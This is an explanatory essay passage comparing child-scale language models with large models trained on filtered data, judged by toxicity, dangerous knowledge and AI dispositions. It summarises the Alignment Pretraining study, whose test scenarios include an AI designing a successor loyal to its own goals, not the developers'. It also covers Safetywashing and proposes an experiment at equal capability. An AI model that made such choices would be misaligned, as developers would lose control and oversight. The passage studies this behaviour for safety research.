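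Child-scale models do badly on this second meaning. Trhlik and colleagues showed that the original BabyLM corpus was not clean, and a clean one would remove only part of the problem. Nobody has tested whether a little toxic text makes a child-scale model easier to correct. Li's best mixture included about 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts, while the toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus amount to perhaps 3 million words, so Li's result may not carry over to child-scale models.

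Large models trained on filtered data are not reliably harmless either, but developers can add refusals, explanations and steering to them. These methods only work if the model understands the request. A child-scale model may be unable to help a fraudster, but it would also be unable to help other users.

### How text about AI affects a model's choices

A model might also learn from its training text how an AI is supposed to behave. If it was trained on many stories about AI systems betraying their makers, it may act the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, most text about AI was filtered out. For two others, invented documents were added, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly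 or well in high-stakes situations.

The models then answered thousands of two-option questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

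| Training text | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Part of the difference remained after every model was trained to follow instructions. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the harmful option 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which resembles the result with 4chan. Adding the good examples lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

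The evidence is strong that training text affects these answers, but choosing between two written options is very different from having an aim. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures a model's tendencies, not whether it could carry out a plan. They also trained only one model per condition.

The test would be useless for child-scale models, because a model that understands none of the questions picks at random and scores about 50%, which would make it look worse than the ordinary large model. Most child-scale text presumably contains little about AI, which might help slightly if the effect carries over to small models. But simple text can still describe bad intentions, as some stories in SimpleStories do.

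An aim is dangerous mainly when a system can plan and act on it over many steps. A model that loses track of what is in a box cannot do that, so child-scale models are very safe in this third sense. Large models trained on filtered data are less safe in this sense, and filtering is probably a less promising way to make them safe than the good examples, which had a larger effect.

### Safe because they are weak

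Critics of child-scale training can argue that the models are safe only because they are weak. The models lack most knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. They can also barely use a document and cannot plan, which keeps them from misusing documents or pursuing harmful plans. If so, the safety will disappear as developers improve the models. The better child-scale models also showed more bias, which is some evidence for this view. Some of the most effective improvements also rely on text from a larger model, which can introduce outside knowledge.

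Defenders can reply that a weak model is enough for many jobs. A program that sorts customer complaints doesn't need to know chemistry. Roland and colleagues cite least privilege, an established rule of computer security that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. A model that can do only one small job follows this rule closely, and its developer does not have to rely on data filtering or on the model refusing harmful requests.

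The reply is right, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. If a complaint sorter can output only one of ten labels, its users cannot get anything dangerous out of it, whatever the model learned in training. A large model would be just as safe there and probably more accurate. If the product writes freely, as a talking toy does, a child-scale model's weakness does not stop it from being offensive. The case for using a weak model is strongest when the job is narrow and the model runs on a device that the customer owns. The customer could extract and retrain the model, but would have very little to work with if it were child-scale.

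Another advantage of a small corpus, which does not depend on the model being weak, is that people can read all of it. At 250 words a minute, 100 million words take about 6,700 hours, so ten people could finish in roughly four months of full-time work. They would make mistakes but notice things that a word search misses. Nobody can read 10 trillion words, so the developers of large models have to depend on classifiers. Reading the whole corpus could be worth the cost for a children's product, although no team seems to have tried it.

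### Comparing models of equal capability

A model with random weights would show no dangerous knowledge on any test, because it is incapable. Researchers would have to compare a child-scale model with an equally capable model trained on filtered data to show that child-scale training makes models safer and not just weaker.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily capability distorts safety scores. The researchers gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on general tests, then checked how closely various safety tests followed it. MT-Bench, which is often used to measure whether a model does what people want, had a 79% correlation with capability. Developers could therefore present a bigger model as a safer one. Child-scale models would raise the opposite problem, because a less capable model looks safer on any test of dangerous knowledge.

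No published study appears to have compared a child-scale model with a filtered large model at equal capability. The filtering studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and some come close to a fair comparison of the two. O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, the same amount of training and almost the same general scores, so the difference in biology must come mostly from the filter. The slowdown and the compute ratio also compare models at equal loss.

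It is hard to compare the two kinds of model at equal capability, partly because the obvious methods fail. If researchers shrink the filtered model until it is as weak as a BabyLM entry, both will score at chance on any dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford had this problem when they gave medical exams to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters. Even the unfiltered models did so badly that the exams could not show whether filtering had worked. And nobody knows how to make a child-scale model as capable as a filtered one with 6.9 billion parameters.

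A more practical approach would be to fine-tune a child-scale model and a large model trained on filtered data until they do one useful task, such as sorting complaints, equally well. Researchers could then measure how well each model answers medical questions, how often it produces toxic text, and how much fine-tuning it takes to teach it a subject that the developer wanted to keep out.

The experiment should include a third model, trained on 100 million words of ordinary web text with the medical content removed. If it had as little medical knowledge as the child-scale model, the small amount of text would explain the safety, and the childlike content would have added nothing. That seems the most likely result for technical knowledge, since a model learns very little of it from 100 million words of almost any text.
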